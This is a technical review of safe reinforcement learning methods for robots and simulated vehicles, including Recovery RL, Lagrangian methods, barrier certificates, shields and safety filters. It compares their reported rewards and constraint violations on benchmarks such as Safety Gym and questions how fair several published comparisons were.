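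The researchers chose a different threshold for each method to make the final policies similarly safe, but this only partly worked. On DoggoGoal1, 22% of Recovery RL's test episodes ended in a violation, compared with 1.3% of WCSAC's.

The counts also leave out violations in the recorded data. Zhang and colleagues kept only the last 100 transitions before each violation. If their total of two million transitions was counted after this cut, the data contain at least 20,000 violations, about twice as many as WCSAC had on any task. If it was counted before the cut, the number of violations may still be large, because half the data came from training an ordinary SAC agent, and the SAC baseline had 12,375 violations on PointGoal1. If the agent that supplied the data had as many, Recovery RL's total on this task, including the recorded data, would be about 12,800, more than twice WCSAC's 5,739.

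Recovery RL's advantage therefore depends on where the recorded violations came from. If they came from a simulator or old logs, training on them causes no new harm. If someone has to crash a real robot to produce them, the Lagrangian method may cause less damage overall.

### Whose risk should the critic estimate?

DEA-RRL was designed to fix Recovery RL's low reward. In Zhang and colleagues' implementation of Recovery RL, the critic estimates the risk if the task policy stays in control. An untrained task policy crashes often, so the critic rates many harmless states as dangerous. The researchers compare this to a learner driver who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that they are too dangerous to practise on, even though they would be safe with an instructor who can take over.

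DEA-RRL's critic instead estimates the risk if the recovery policy takes over after the proposed action. This separates safe states from dead ends, where no policy can avoid a violation, such as when the agent is too close to a wall to brake in time. Suppose that every dead end leads to a violation within H steps, the environment is deterministic, and the critic and recovery policy are perfect. An action that leads to a safe state then has a value of 0, and one that leads to a dead end has a value of at least γ^H. With γ = 0.9 and H = 5, γ^H is about 0.59, so any threshold above 0 and up to 0.59 separates the two.

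In practice, the guarantee doesn't hold exactly because critics make errors and environments are partly random, so the team recommends a small threshold. On PointGoal1, DEA-RRL's reward was 14.1, compared with 1.2 for Recovery RL, and it had 42% fewer violations during training. On DoggoGoal1, the two methods had equal rewards, and DEA-RRL had 29% more violations during training but far fewer in the final test.

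Unlike Recovery RL, DEA-RRL also freezes its critic and recovery policy after pretraining, so the task policy learns in an environment with fixed rules. It trains the critic on recorded data with expectile regression, which lets the critic learn from the better recorded actions without rating actions that nobody tried. The team also tested Recovery RL with a critic that estimates the recovery policy's risk, but without expectile regression. This version was less cautious than the original but still intervened often and earned little reward, so the choice of which policy's risk to estimate explains only part of the improvement.

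In another test, the researchers attached each method's pretrained critic and recovery policy to a SAC policy that had learned the task without any concern for safety. The results on CarGoal1 show how much the critics differ:

| Agent on CarGoal1 | Test episodes with a violation | Reward | Steps controlled by the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 73.0% | 16.7 | None |
| SAC with Recovery RL's critic | 3.4% | 0.1 | 61% |
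| SAC with DEA-RRL's critic | 2.8% | 8.2 | 33% |

The critics from Recovery RL and DEA-RRL made the agent about equally safe, but Recovery RL's intervened so often that the agent hardly did its task. On DoggoGoal1, SAC with DEA-RRL's critic earned a reward of 13.3 and had violations in only 0.2% of test episodes, which is better on both measures than any of the methods that trained with constraints. The recovery policy chose 78% of the actions, which is surprising because it has no information about the task. SAC had 31,450 violations while learning to walk to its targets, so this approach only makes sense if the agent can learn the task where violations do no harm.

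### Recovery RL without pretraining

In SafeRL-Kit, every method learns from scratch with TD3, an off-policy algorithm similar to SAC. Recovery RL's critic trains for the first 20% of the run without influencing the agent's actions. The Lagrangian method also has a cost critic, which it uses as a penalty. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results, with costs per episode:

| Method | SpeedLimit: reward | SpeedLimit: cost | SpeedLimit: cost rate | MetaDrive: success | MetaDrive: cost | MetaDrive: cost rate |
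|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | 624 | 187 | 0.43 | 78% | 14.2 | 0.05 |
| Safety Layer | 652 | 76 | 0.33 | 73% | 12.9 | 0.04 |
| Off-policy Lagrangian | 566 | 7.3 | 0.06 | 74% | 9.2 | 0.02 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 632 | 7.8 | 0.07 | 68% | 3.3 | 0.01 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 685 | 5.4 | 0.02 | 73% | 4.3 | 0.01 |

On SpeedLimit, Recovery RL broke the speed limit on 187 of 500 steps, or 37% of the time. The paper's text gives the figure as about 10%, which doesn't match its table. Over the whole run, Recovery RL's cost rate of 0.43 amounts to about 215,000 unsafe steps, compared with 30,000 for the Lagrangian method.

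Part of the gap comes from the first 20% of training, when Recovery RL's critic has no influence. An unconstrained agent speeds on nearly every step once it has learned to drive, so this period could add as much as 0.20 to the cost rate. But the remaining 0.23 is almost four times the Lagrangian method's total.

The gap was smaller on MetaDrive. Recovery RL reached its destination slightly more often, and the confidence intervals for the two methods' final costs overlap. The difference in cost rate, 0.05 against 0.02, is clearer.

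Zhang and colleagues think errors in the critic's estimates are probably the main cause of Recovery RL's poor results. The critic's equation may be another cause. It leaves out everything after the first violation, so in these tests, where episodes continue, every unsafe step has a value of exactly 1. Suppose a car is driving at twice the speed limit and needs five steps to slow to the limit. Braking and accelerating both lead to an unsafe next step, so both have a value of 1, and the recovery policy can't learn from the critic to brake. An ordinary cost critic with γ = 0.99 would give braking a value of about 4.9 and continued speeding a value of up to 100. The Lagrangian method uses this kind of critic, so it doesn't have this problem.

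SafeRL-Kit's Recovery RL also used settings far from those of the original tests. Thananjeyan and colleagues used discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85, so recovery could start at most eight steps before an inevitable violation. SafeRL-Kit used a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, so with an accurate critic, recovery would start up to 229 steps before one, almost half of a SpeedLimit episode. In the original tests, the critic could barely distinguish safe areas from dangerous ones when the discount factor was too high.

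Pretraining is probably the most important difference between the SafeRL-Kit tests and the DEA-RRL tests. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed it, Recovery RL did much worse on their block-lifting task. The SafeRL-Kit results are therefore good evidence against using Recovery RL on continuing tasks without pretraining, but weak evidence about how the method performs as designed.

### Changing the critic or the penalty

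The two best methods in SafeRL-Kit use a cost critic to train the policy but not to replace its actions. Feasible Actor-Critic is a Lagrangian method that uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. An ordinary Lagrangian method can meet its cost limit on average by being very safe from easy starting positions and unsafe from hard ones. Feasible Actor-Critic applies the limit to every starting position from which the agent can meet it.

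Exact Penalty Optimization, Zhang and colleagues' own method, replaces the multiplier with a fixed weight κ and penalises only the excess over the limit δ. The policy minimises

−Q(s,a) + κ·max(0, Q_C(s,a) − δ),

where Q estimates reward and Q_C estimates cost. The method relies on a theorem about penalties. If κ is at least as large as the multiplier at the best solution, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. For example, if the agent can gain at most two units of reward for each unit of excess cost, a penalty of five units makes the excess never worth it. The team used κ = 5 on both tasks.

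Exact Penalty Optimization had the highest reward and lowest cost on SpeedLimit, while Feasible Actor-Critic had the lowest cost on MetaDrive. Both methods' critics learn from the same cost signal as the Lagrangian method's critic, so the improvement seems to come from the penalty. But no method came close to the intended limit, a discounted cost of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, that limit corresponds to about one unsafe step in 1,000, or 0.5 per SpeedLimit episode, and the lowest average on SpeedLimit was 5.4.

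Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, change what the critic learns. They argue that a cost of 1 for each violation creates a paradox, because an agent is penalized only when it does something dangerous. An agent that stopped committing violations would receive no more penalties and would lose its knowledge of the danger. In their Safety Gym example, standard constrained methods with a cost limit of zero never settled on a policy without violations.

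Their method, safe set actor-critic (SSAC), uses a safety index that rises before a violation happens. For collisions, the index is

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ.

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance, and ḋ is how fast the distance is changing, which is negative when the robot is approaching. The designer chooses σ, n and k. With σ = 0.1, n = 1, k = 0.5 and d_min = 0.5 metres, a robot 1.5 metres away that approaches at 1 metre per second has an index of −0.4, which is safe. At 2 metres per second, the index is 0.1, and the robot has to lower the index even though it is still farther away than d_min.

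SSAC's critic predicts how far the next value of the index will exceed its allowed maximum, and a multiplier for each state penalises the policy for this excess. Like Safety Layer, the critic looks only one step ahead, but that is enough to detect when the robot is approaching too fast because the index includes the robot's speed. The method assumes that some action can always keep the index within its allowed range, and the designer has to choose the index's settings to make this true.

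Ma and colleagues report that the converged policies had no violations in any test environment, including Safety Gym and driving tasks with a real vehicle controller. The agent can still have violations before training converges. SSAC also needs more information than a standard Lagrangian method, because the designer has to know what the danger is and the robot has to measure its distance from the danger and the speed of approach.

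### Results at a cost limit of zero

With a cost limit d of zero, the ordinary Lagrangian update can never lower the multiplier, because it changes the multiplier by η(J_C − d) and the cost J_C can't be negative. If η = 0.01 and the first ten batches average 60 unsafe steps per episode, the multiplier rises by 6 and stays at least that high for the rest of training. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A small value may permit unsafe behaviour, while a large one may make the agent permanently too cautious.

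SB-TRPO has no Lagrange multiplier. Before each update, it calculates how much a limited change to the policy could reduce cost if reward were ignored. The update must then achieve a fixed share of that reduction, 75% in the main tests, and it increases reward as far as these limits allow. For example, if cost could fall from 40 to 30 in one update, the method requires a fall to at most 32.5.

Each cell gives the average reward, the average cost and the share of episodes without any violation near the end of training. The navigation tasks are the level 2 versions, which have the most hazards:

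| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 0.28 / 99% | 8.7 / 22 / 86% | 13 / 18 / 81% |
| Point Push | 0.43 / 8.0 / 79% | −0.47 / 27 / 59% | −0.65 / 9.3 / 78% |
| Car Push | 0.53 / 14 / 71% | −0.2 / 34 / 65% | −0.21 / 6.3 / 89% |
| Point Goal | 2.4 / 18 / 68% | 2.8 / 42 / 47% | 0.11 / 17 / 79% |
| Car Goal | 2.1 / 18 / 66% | 2.6 / 54 / 45% | 0.29 / 16 / 75% |
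| Hopper Velocity | 860 / 0.0003 / 100% | 890 / 2.9 / 58% | 160 / 2.1 / 60% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 49 / 0.87 / 98% | 40 / 6.5 / 57% | 21 / 6.3 / 33% |

SB-TRPO was safer than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian was safer than SB-TRPO on Car Push and both Goal tasks, but it earned almost no reward on those tasks. On the harder tasks, every method had a cost far above zero. Even after 20 million steps with a cost limit of zero, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Point Goal was 42, well above the usual limit of 25.

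Average cost also doesn't show how violations are distributed across episodes. On Point Goal, 68% of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violations, but the average cost was 18, so the other 32% must have averaged about 56 unsafe steps.

SB-TRPO's main version has no critic. It uses complete episodes to calculate how much reward and cost followed each action. Wagner and colleagues also tested a version with a learned critic. It reached a similar balance of reward and safety after they raised the required share of the cost reduction from 75% to 80%, but it needed more than ten times as much computation. A method can therefore beat PPO-Lagrangian at a cost limit of zero without a critic.

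JointSAC relies on critics much more. Like SSAC, it learns from a graded measure of danger. The designer provides a margin g, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For example, g could be the speed limit minus the robot's speed. The safety critic estimates the smallest margin the robot will have from now on, instead of adding up costs. If the margins over the next three steps are 3, 2 and −1, the critic's estimate is close to −1 when the discount factor is close to 1.

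A second critic estimates the value of each action for the task but caps it at K times the safety critic's estimate, where K is a large constant. Suppose K = 800, the value used for the Hopper task, and the agent has three choices:

| Action | Task value | Smallest future margin | K times the margin | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 50 | −0.02 | −16 | −16 |
| Run | 40 | 0.05 | 40 | 40 |
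| Walk | 20 | 0.10 | 80 | 20 |

The agent runs, because sprinting would eventually break the limit. With K = 100, the caps would be −2, 5 and 10, and the agent would walk. A small K therefore makes the agent too cautious, but Rao and colleagues found that a very large K can make training unstable.

They tested JointSAC on 11 tasks with five seeds and 300 test episodes per seed, or 1,500 episodes per task. In three of the tasks, a robot has to stay upright, and in the other eight, it also has to keep within a speed limit. An adversary pushed the robot's body to make it fall or break the limit, and all the baselines trained with an adversary as well. One baseline was a safety filter that used a safety critic trained beforehand. Each cell gives the average reward and cost per episode:

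| Task | JointSAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | Learned safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 755 / 0.40 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 1,170 / 0.00 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 999 / 0.00 | 1,000 / 0.00 | 506 / 0.60 | 1,000 / 0.00 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 701 / 0.27 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 973 / 0.00 |
| Ant Velocity, v0 | 941 / 0.00 | 1,252 / 0.12 | 113 / 0.89 | 674 / 0.05 |
| Ant Velocity, v1 | 941 / 0.00 | 582 / 0.97 | 63 / 1.03 | 633 / 0.00 |
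| Half-Cheetah Velocity, v0 | 1,783 / 0.00 | 2,256 / 0.15 | 2,214 / 152.87 | 986 / 0.01 |
| Half-Cheetah Velocity, v1 | 2,238 / 0.00 | 1,687 / 0.47 | 2,296 / 0.36 | 1,152 / 0.00 |
| Hopper Velocity, v0 | 1,056 / 0.00 | 1,046 / 17.06 | 1,016 / 1.38 | 974 / 0.00 |
| Hopper Velocity, v1 | 1,329 / 0.02 | 1,027 / 0.00 | 1,274 / 4.11 | 1,001 / 0.00 |
| Walker Velocity, v0 | 1,842 / 0.01 | 462 / 0.76 | 1,583 / 1.56 | 547 / 0.35 |
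| Walker Velocity, v1 | 2,057 / 0.02 | 433 / 0.60 | 1,178 / 1.52 | 576 / 0.21 |

JointSAC had a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian on all 11 tasks and than SAC-Lagrangian on nine. It also earned more reward than each of them on eight tasks. The comparison with SAC-Lagrangian is more informative because both methods build on SAC and have a cost or safety critic.

The learned filter also had costs close to zero, although its rewards were mostly much lower. Its critic learns from margins too, whereas the Lagrangian baselines penalise the agent only after a violation. The low costs may therefore come mainly from learning from margins, and the high rewards from combining safety and reward in one value. The study didn't test SAC-Lagrangian with access to the margins, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

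Some of the differences depend on very few runs. PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 152.87 on Half-Cheetah has a standard deviation of 341 across the five seeds, which could be the result of one run with about 760 unsafe steps per episode and four with almost none. JointSAC's cost of 0.03 on Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, still means about 45 falls in 1,500 episodes, and a cost that rounds to 0.00 could include up to seven unsafe steps in as many episodes.

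The researchers also chose K separately for each environment, using the largest value that caused no violations or instability. This gave JointSAC an advantage on the measure they used to compare the methods.

Neither study reports the total number of violations during training. Wagner and colleagues assume that agents train in a simulator or a controlled environment, where violations do little harm. Rao and colleagues show training curves in which JointSAC's costs are mostly near zero, but they say that safety throughout training would also require a safe starting policy and a safe way to explore.

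### How much comes from using fewer samples?

An agent that learns in fewer steps has fewer chances to do something unsafe. Off-policy methods often need fewer steps because they reuse old experience. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to use them for driving. They trained for 500,000 steps on SpeedLimit, while Ray and colleagues used 10 million for Safety Gym's simpler robots.

Run length can have a large effect on the number of violations. An on-policy agent that exactly meets Safety Gym's usual limit has a cost rate of 0.025, or 250,000 unsafe steps in 10 million. SafeRL-Kit's off-policy Lagrangian method had a cost rate of 0.06 on SpeedLimit, more than twice as high, but only 30,000 unsafe steps in total. A method can therefore have fewer violations because its run was shorter, even if it was less safe at each step. The two totals don't measure the benefit of off-policy learning,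 because the tasks differ.

Off-policy learning alone doesn't ensure better results. In SafeRL-Kit, Recovery RL and the Lagrangian method used the same learning algorithm, network size and run length, but Recovery RL took about seven times as many unsafe steps on SpeedLimit. In the JointSAC study, SAC-Lagrangian, which is off-policy, and PPO-Lagrangian, which is on-policy, both trained for 5 million steps. SAC-Lagrangian had the lower final cost on eight of the 11 tasks but the higher reward on only five, so it had no clear overall advantage.

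The DEA-RRL tests offer the best evidence on where the reduction comes from, because all four methods that trained online were off-policy. Adding up the violations over the five tasks gives:

| Method | Violations during training | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, unconstrained | 63,647 | |
| WCSAC: adds a cost critic and a multiplier | 25,667 | −60% |
| Recovery RL: pretraining and a recovery policy instead of a multiplier | 2,363 | −91% |
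| DEA-RRL: a different critic, frozen after pretraining | 1,933 | −18% |

If the methods trained online for equally long, fewer samples can't explain these reductions. Recovery RL used two million more transitions than WCSAC, all recorded before online training began. The largest reduction came with pretraining and the recovery policy together, and the tests don't show how much each contributed. Changing the critic improved reward much more than it reduced violations.

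To separate the effect of the recovery policy from that of the pretraining data, researchers would have to give the Lagrangian method the same pretrained critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this on their own tasks, and Recovery RL still outperformed the Lagrangian method on most of them, which suggests that the recovery policy helps beyond what the data provides. Neither of the two studies that tested Recovery RL on a shared benchmark included this baseline.

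## Do critic-based methods beat shields and safety filters?

In most published comparisons, shields and filters that simulate the future had fewer violations than methods that rely on a learned critic alone, and some of these shields and filters had none. But they usually started with more knowledge, such as a simulator, a safe policy or an exact description of the unsafe states. The counts also often leave out violations during preparation. None of the Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium tests covered below includes Recovery RL or CSC. The only direct evidence about Recovery RL comes from four small control tasks, where it did badly, but it was run with unusual settings.

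### What each method has to know

The classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues needs a formal model of the environment and blocks any action after which a violation could become unavoidable. A probabilistic shield also needs the probability of each event. It blocks an action if the chance of a violation would exceed a bound even if the agent then acted as safely as possible, so it can allow a small risk that a classical shield would block. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses bounds between 0.1% and 5%, on tasks with 81 to about 100,000 states. These calculations cover every state, which rules them out for most robots. In one version of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, the car observes 72 numbers, and ten possible values for each would give 10⁷² states.

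Model predictive shielding checks only the states just ahead. Before each action, the program simulates it followed by a trusted backup policy. It allows the action if the backup policy then reaches a known safe state, such as standing still, without a violation on the way. Suppose the proposed action is to accelerate a car near a wall. If the simulated car can still brake in time, the program allows the action. If the simulated car hits the wall, the program brakes the real car at once, which is still safe because the previous action passed the same test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) points out that the original method and several extensions assume a known, deterministic environment.

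Other shields learn the dynamics. Goodall and Belardinelli use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, but their method still requires a backup controller and a set of states that this controller never leaves. Luo and Ma (2022) designed CRABS, described in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, to avoid violations during training. It requires a safe starting policy and a description of the unsafe states.

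*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) had already described a method that requires none of these, called approximate model-based shielding (AMBS). AMBS learns a backup policy and a world model, which is a neural network that predicts future observations and costs. It samples possible futures from the world model and switches to the backup policy if too many contain a violation. When sampling, it assumes that the task policy stays in control, whereas model predictive shielding assumes that the backup policy takes over after one action. AMBS therefore tends to intervene earlier, for the same reason that Recovery RL's critic was too cautious in the DEA-RRL tests.

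Filters at the other end of the scale use only a learned value. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents one that overrides an action when the predicted safety margin is too small. Recovery RL is another example. Its model-based version also learns the dynamics, but uses them only to plan the recovery, and the critic's estimate alone determines when recovery starts.

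| Method | Needed beforehand | When an action is overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | A formal model of all possible events | A violation could become unavoidable |
| Probabilistic shield | The probability of each event | The lowest achievable risk is above a bound |
| Model predictive shielding | Accurate dynamics, a backup policy, a known safe state | The simulated backup policy fails to reach safety |
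| Gaussian process shield | A backup controller and a set of states it never leaves | Recovery is not likely enough |
| CRABS | A safe policy and a description of the unsafe states | A learned model predicts that the agent will leave the certified region |
| AMBS | Only a cost signal during training | Too many sampled futures contain a violation |
| Value-based filter | A safety margin for each state and a long training phase | The predicted margin is too small |
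| Recovery RL | Recorded transitions that include violations | The estimated risk is above a threshold |

The tests in the last column are similar, but the middle column mixes different kinds of knowledge. Recovery RL requires less knowledge of the dynamics than a classical shield, but unlike the shield, it requires examples of accidents. Which requirement is easier to meet depends on the task. Engineers can write down a water tank's dynamics in a few lines, but for a gripper among loose blocks, it may be easier to collect examples by tipping some blocks over than to model them.

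### CRABS and barrier certificates

Luo and Ma argue that SQRL, CSC and Recovery RL can't avoid violations during training, because they learn what is dangerous by comparing safe and unsafe runs. CRABS instead uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that meets three conditions:

- h is at least 0 in the starting state,
- h is below 0 in every unsafe state,
- whenever h is at least 0, the policy's next action leads to a state where h is again at least 0.

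An agent that starts with h at or above 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state. Suppose a cart is x metres from a wall, approaches it at v metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its braking distance is v²/2, so we can use h = x − v²/2. At 3 metres and a speed of 2, h is 1 and the cart can stop. At 1 metre and the same speed, h is −1, so the cart hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink equally fast, so h stays constant, and a policy that brakes fully whenever h reaches 0 therefore meets the third condition.

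Engineers often design such functions by hand. CRABS learns one of the form

h(s) = 1 − log(1 + exp(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s),

where f is a neural network and s₀ is the starting state. The designer supplies B, which is close to 0 in most safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. In the starting state, h is about 1 − log 2, or 0.31. In an unsafe state, B alone brings h below 0. The first two conditions therefore hold whatever the network learns, and training only has to achieve the third.

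The program searches 10,000 candidate states for places where the policy might leave the certified region (the states where h is at least 0). It then adjusts h and the policy to remove these failures. Five neural networks predict the next state, and all five predictions must stay inside the region. To explore, the program samples 100 actions from a noisy version of the policy and takes one that passes this test, or the certified policy's own action if none does. As new data make the predictions more accurate, the certified region can grow.

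Luo and Ma tested CRABS on two tasks with a pendulum and two with a pole on a cart, with four runs per task. The state has only two to four dimensions. In three of the tasks, the best policy has to operate close to the safety limit. In Swing, for example, the agent earns more reward for swinging the pole further, but tilting it more than 86 degrees is a violation and ends the episode.

CRABS had no violations in any run. SQRL and Recovery RL had about as many unsafe episodes as plain SAC on three tasks. On Swing, SAC had the fewest unsafe episodes of the three and Recovery RL had the most. Even on the pendulum, every earlier method needed at least 80 unsafe episodes to learn. SAC earned the highest reward on the two cart tasks, so CRABS gave up some reward for safety there.

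The learned certificate made a large difference. A version of CRABS with a handmade certificate had many violations and low rewards, although it started from the same safe policy and also learned the dynamics. But learning certificates is slow, and took 33 of the roughly 60 hours of a run on Swing. Luo and Ma expect the method to have difficulty in higher dimensions, because the learned dynamics become less accurate. They also don't claim a formal guarantee for the whole method.

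### Was the CRABS comparison fair?

CRABS assumes that someone supplies a policy that is safe but earns little reward. In the experiments, Luo and Ma produced it by running SAC for 100,000 steps, checking the policy every 10,000 steps and keeping the first safe version. They don't count violations during this phase, so CRABS's total of zero violations covers only the training that follows. SAC had many violations in the main tests, so it probably had some in this phase too.

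For the two cart tasks, CRABS also received 500 safe episodes of 1,000 steps each, or 500,000 steps in total, to train its first model of the dynamics. SQRL and Recovery RL received 40,000 recorded steps, half from a random policy and half from the safe starting policy. Luo and Ma leave the violations in these recordings out of the totals too, so all three methods benefited from preparation that the totals don't count.

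Luo and Ma changed Recovery RL in two ways that probably hurt its performance. Thananjeyan and colleagues had recorded deliberate violations near the relevant obstacles, whereas Luo and Ma used a random policy, which fails only in the ways it happens to come across. They also set the risk threshold to 0.5 and the discount factor to 0.6, so an action that is certain to cause a violation two steps later has a value of 0.6² = 0.36, which is below the threshold. Recovery can therefore start at most one step before a certain violation, which is too late to reverse the motion of a swinging pole. In the original tests, it could start two to eight steps before.

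Luo and Ma chose these values by tuning, so earlier recovery may have worked even worse on their tasks. But they report that on Swing, Recovery RL had few violations after about 400 episodes, which suggests that its critic needed better examples at the start.

The penalties also differed. SAC lost 30 points for each violation, while Recovery RL lost none, which matches its design. In the pendulum tasks, however, the reward is never positive, so ending the episode early spares the agent further losses. Once the pole has tilted badly, letting it fall may therefore earn a higher return than saving it.

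SQRL was even further from its original design, because it received the same recordings as Recovery RL instead of practising on an easier task.

The CRABS tests are therefore good evidence that a learned model and certificate can prevent violations on small tasks from a safe start, but weak evidence that Recovery RL, when used as intended, is no safer than SAC.

### Two filters with the same fallback policy

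Oh and colleagues tested two filters on tasks adapted from Safety-Gymnasium. In Goal, a car drives to a fixed target among four pillars. In Circle, it drives fast around a circle inside a walled square. Colliding or crossing a wall ends the episode and counts as one violation, whereas episodes in the standard tasks continue.

Both filters use the same fallback policy and the same type of learned safety value, which predicts the smallest future margin (the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 2 centimetres). The value-based filter relies on this prediction alone. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car comes almost to a stop without a violation. A stationary car stays safe in these tasks, so if the simulator is exact, any action that passes this test is guaranteed to be safe.

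The task policy trained with SAC for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The results cover five seeds:

| Method | Violations on Goal | Violations on Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | 0 | 0 |
| Value-based filter | Above 0, fewer than SAC and CPO | Above 0, fewer than SAC and CPO |
| SAC, unfiltered | Second most | Most |
| CPO | Most | Second most |

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the rollout-based filter prevented violations across the five seeds for 500,000 steps on Goal and 750,000 on Circle. They report the non-zero violation totals only as curves.

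These totals leave out the training of the filters. The fallback policy and the safety value learned by trial and error in the simulator for 2 million steps, 20 times as long as the task policy trained on Goal and 13 times as long as it trained on Circle. An untrained policy has to hit some walls to learn to avoid them, so this phase probably caused many violations, but Oh and colleagues don't report them. They also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and the fewest violations.

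This is acceptable if the filter learns in a simulator and then protects a real robot, possibly across many tasks. But the rollout-based filter then depends on how well the simulator matches the robot. These tests used the same physics for the filter's predictions and for the environment, so the filter was never tested with wrong predictions.

Neither filter lowered the final reward. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and got the most reward, probably because it spent less time on actions that ended in a collision. On Goal, the policies with filters ended with about the same reward as unfiltered SAC.

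Oh and colleagues also prove that the best policy with a perfect filter earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone, so the agent can still follow any safe policy. The proof doesn't cover a filter that also blocks safe actions, as Recovery RL's critic did in the DEA-RRL tests.

### World models on Safety Gym

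Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on three Safety Gym tasks with camera images as the only input. The baseline was a Lagrangian method built on DreamerV3, the same world model that AMBS uses. Neither method had prior information about the dynamics or recorded violations, so this comparison holds knowledge roughly equal. The table gives the return and the number of violations per training run, averaged over five seeds, for the AMBS version with the simplest penalty:

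| Task and training length | AMBS: return | AMBS: violations | Lagrangian: return | Lagrangian: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | 17.3 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 24,996 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million frames | 10.6 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 52,157 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million frames | 8.9 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 28,639 |

AMBS had 43% to 63% fewer violations but earned 10% to 33% less reward and learned more slowly. In longer runs of 10 million frames on PointGoal1, the simple version became unstable, while two versions with more elaborate penalties kept returns close to the baseline's.

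When Goodall and Belardinelli first applied the AMBS shield without a penalty, returns varied widely. They suspect that the shield and the task policy worked against each other, with the task policy heading for the goal through a hazard, the shield braking, and the task policy proposing the same route again. To prevent this, they penalised the task policy using a critic that estimates future cost. The method that beat the Lagrangian baseline therefore combines a shield with the same kind of penalty that a Lagrangian method uses.

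AMBS's guarantee is also far from the certainty of a classical shield. To estimate the chance of a violation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, AMBS must sample 185 futures if its model is exact and 738 if it is learned. With a learned model, an estimate to within 0.001 would take about 7.4 million samples for each decision. Even for the 0.1 margin, the KL divergence between the learned model's predictions and reality must not exceed 0.0000125 in any state when futures are 20 steps long. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that this requirement is strong and may hold only after the agent has explored enough.

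### A shield that reads only a critic

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) shows that a filter can also do well without a model of the environment. The method gives the agent a cost budget at the start of each episode and tracks what remains. A critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the proposed action would exceed the remaining budget, the filter sometimes takes the safest action instead, just often enough to meet the budget on average.

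For example, suppose 2 units of budget remain, the proposed action has an estimated cost of 5, and the safest action has an estimated cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, ProSh takes the safest action with probability (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 75%, so the expected cost is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. The agent still takes the proposed action a quarter of the time. ProSh therefore limits average cost, as a Lagrangian method does, but unlike a classical shield, it doesn't rule out violations.

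The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error is Δ, the expected discounted cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and a largest error of 0.1, the excess can be as large as 20, twice the budget of 10 that the researchers used on four of their tasks.

ProSh was tested on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds. Its cost stayed below the limit throughout training on the two velocity tasks, and after a short initial period on the two Circle tasks. TD3-Lagrangian, which uses the same basic learning algorithm, exceeded the limit on all six tasks. On the two Goal tasks, where the limit was 5, ProSh's average cost was below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. CPO and FOCOPS earned more reward on the Goal tasks but were less safe. PPO-Saute, which also tracks the remaining budget but has no safety filter, stayed safe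 on both Goal tasks but earned almost no reward.

A filter that uses only a critic can therefore be safer than a Lagrangian method from the same family of algorithms, and it needs no recorded violations or simulator. But Hamel-De le Court and colleagues didn't compare ProSh with a shield that has a model, and they measured safety by average cost, so these results can't be compared with the rollout-based filter's zero violations.

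### What does the extra knowledge buy?

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies one override rule at three levels of knowledge about the environment, and the guarantee differs at each level. The rule allows an action only if the chance of a later violation, with the backup policy in control, is below a small limit. The limits for all steps add up to the total risk the designer accepts. With exact transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. With probabilities learned from data, it holds only with a certain statistical confidence. With a critic alone, the proof shows that the method converges to safe behaviour, which doesn't protect the agent while the critic is still learning. These proofs apply to environments with finitely many states.

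The rule also shows how accurate a critic would have to be. To keep the total risk at 5% over 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.00005 per step. The lowest threshold in the original Recovery RL tests was 0.05, a thousand times higher.

The best experimental evidence comes from Oh and colleagues' two filters, because they share a fallback policy and similar preparation. Simulation at decision time eliminated the violations that occurred when the filter used only the learned value. This also required an exact simulator and the knowledge that a stopped car is safe. The same filter would be harder to build for a walking robot, which has no equally simple safe state in mid-stride.

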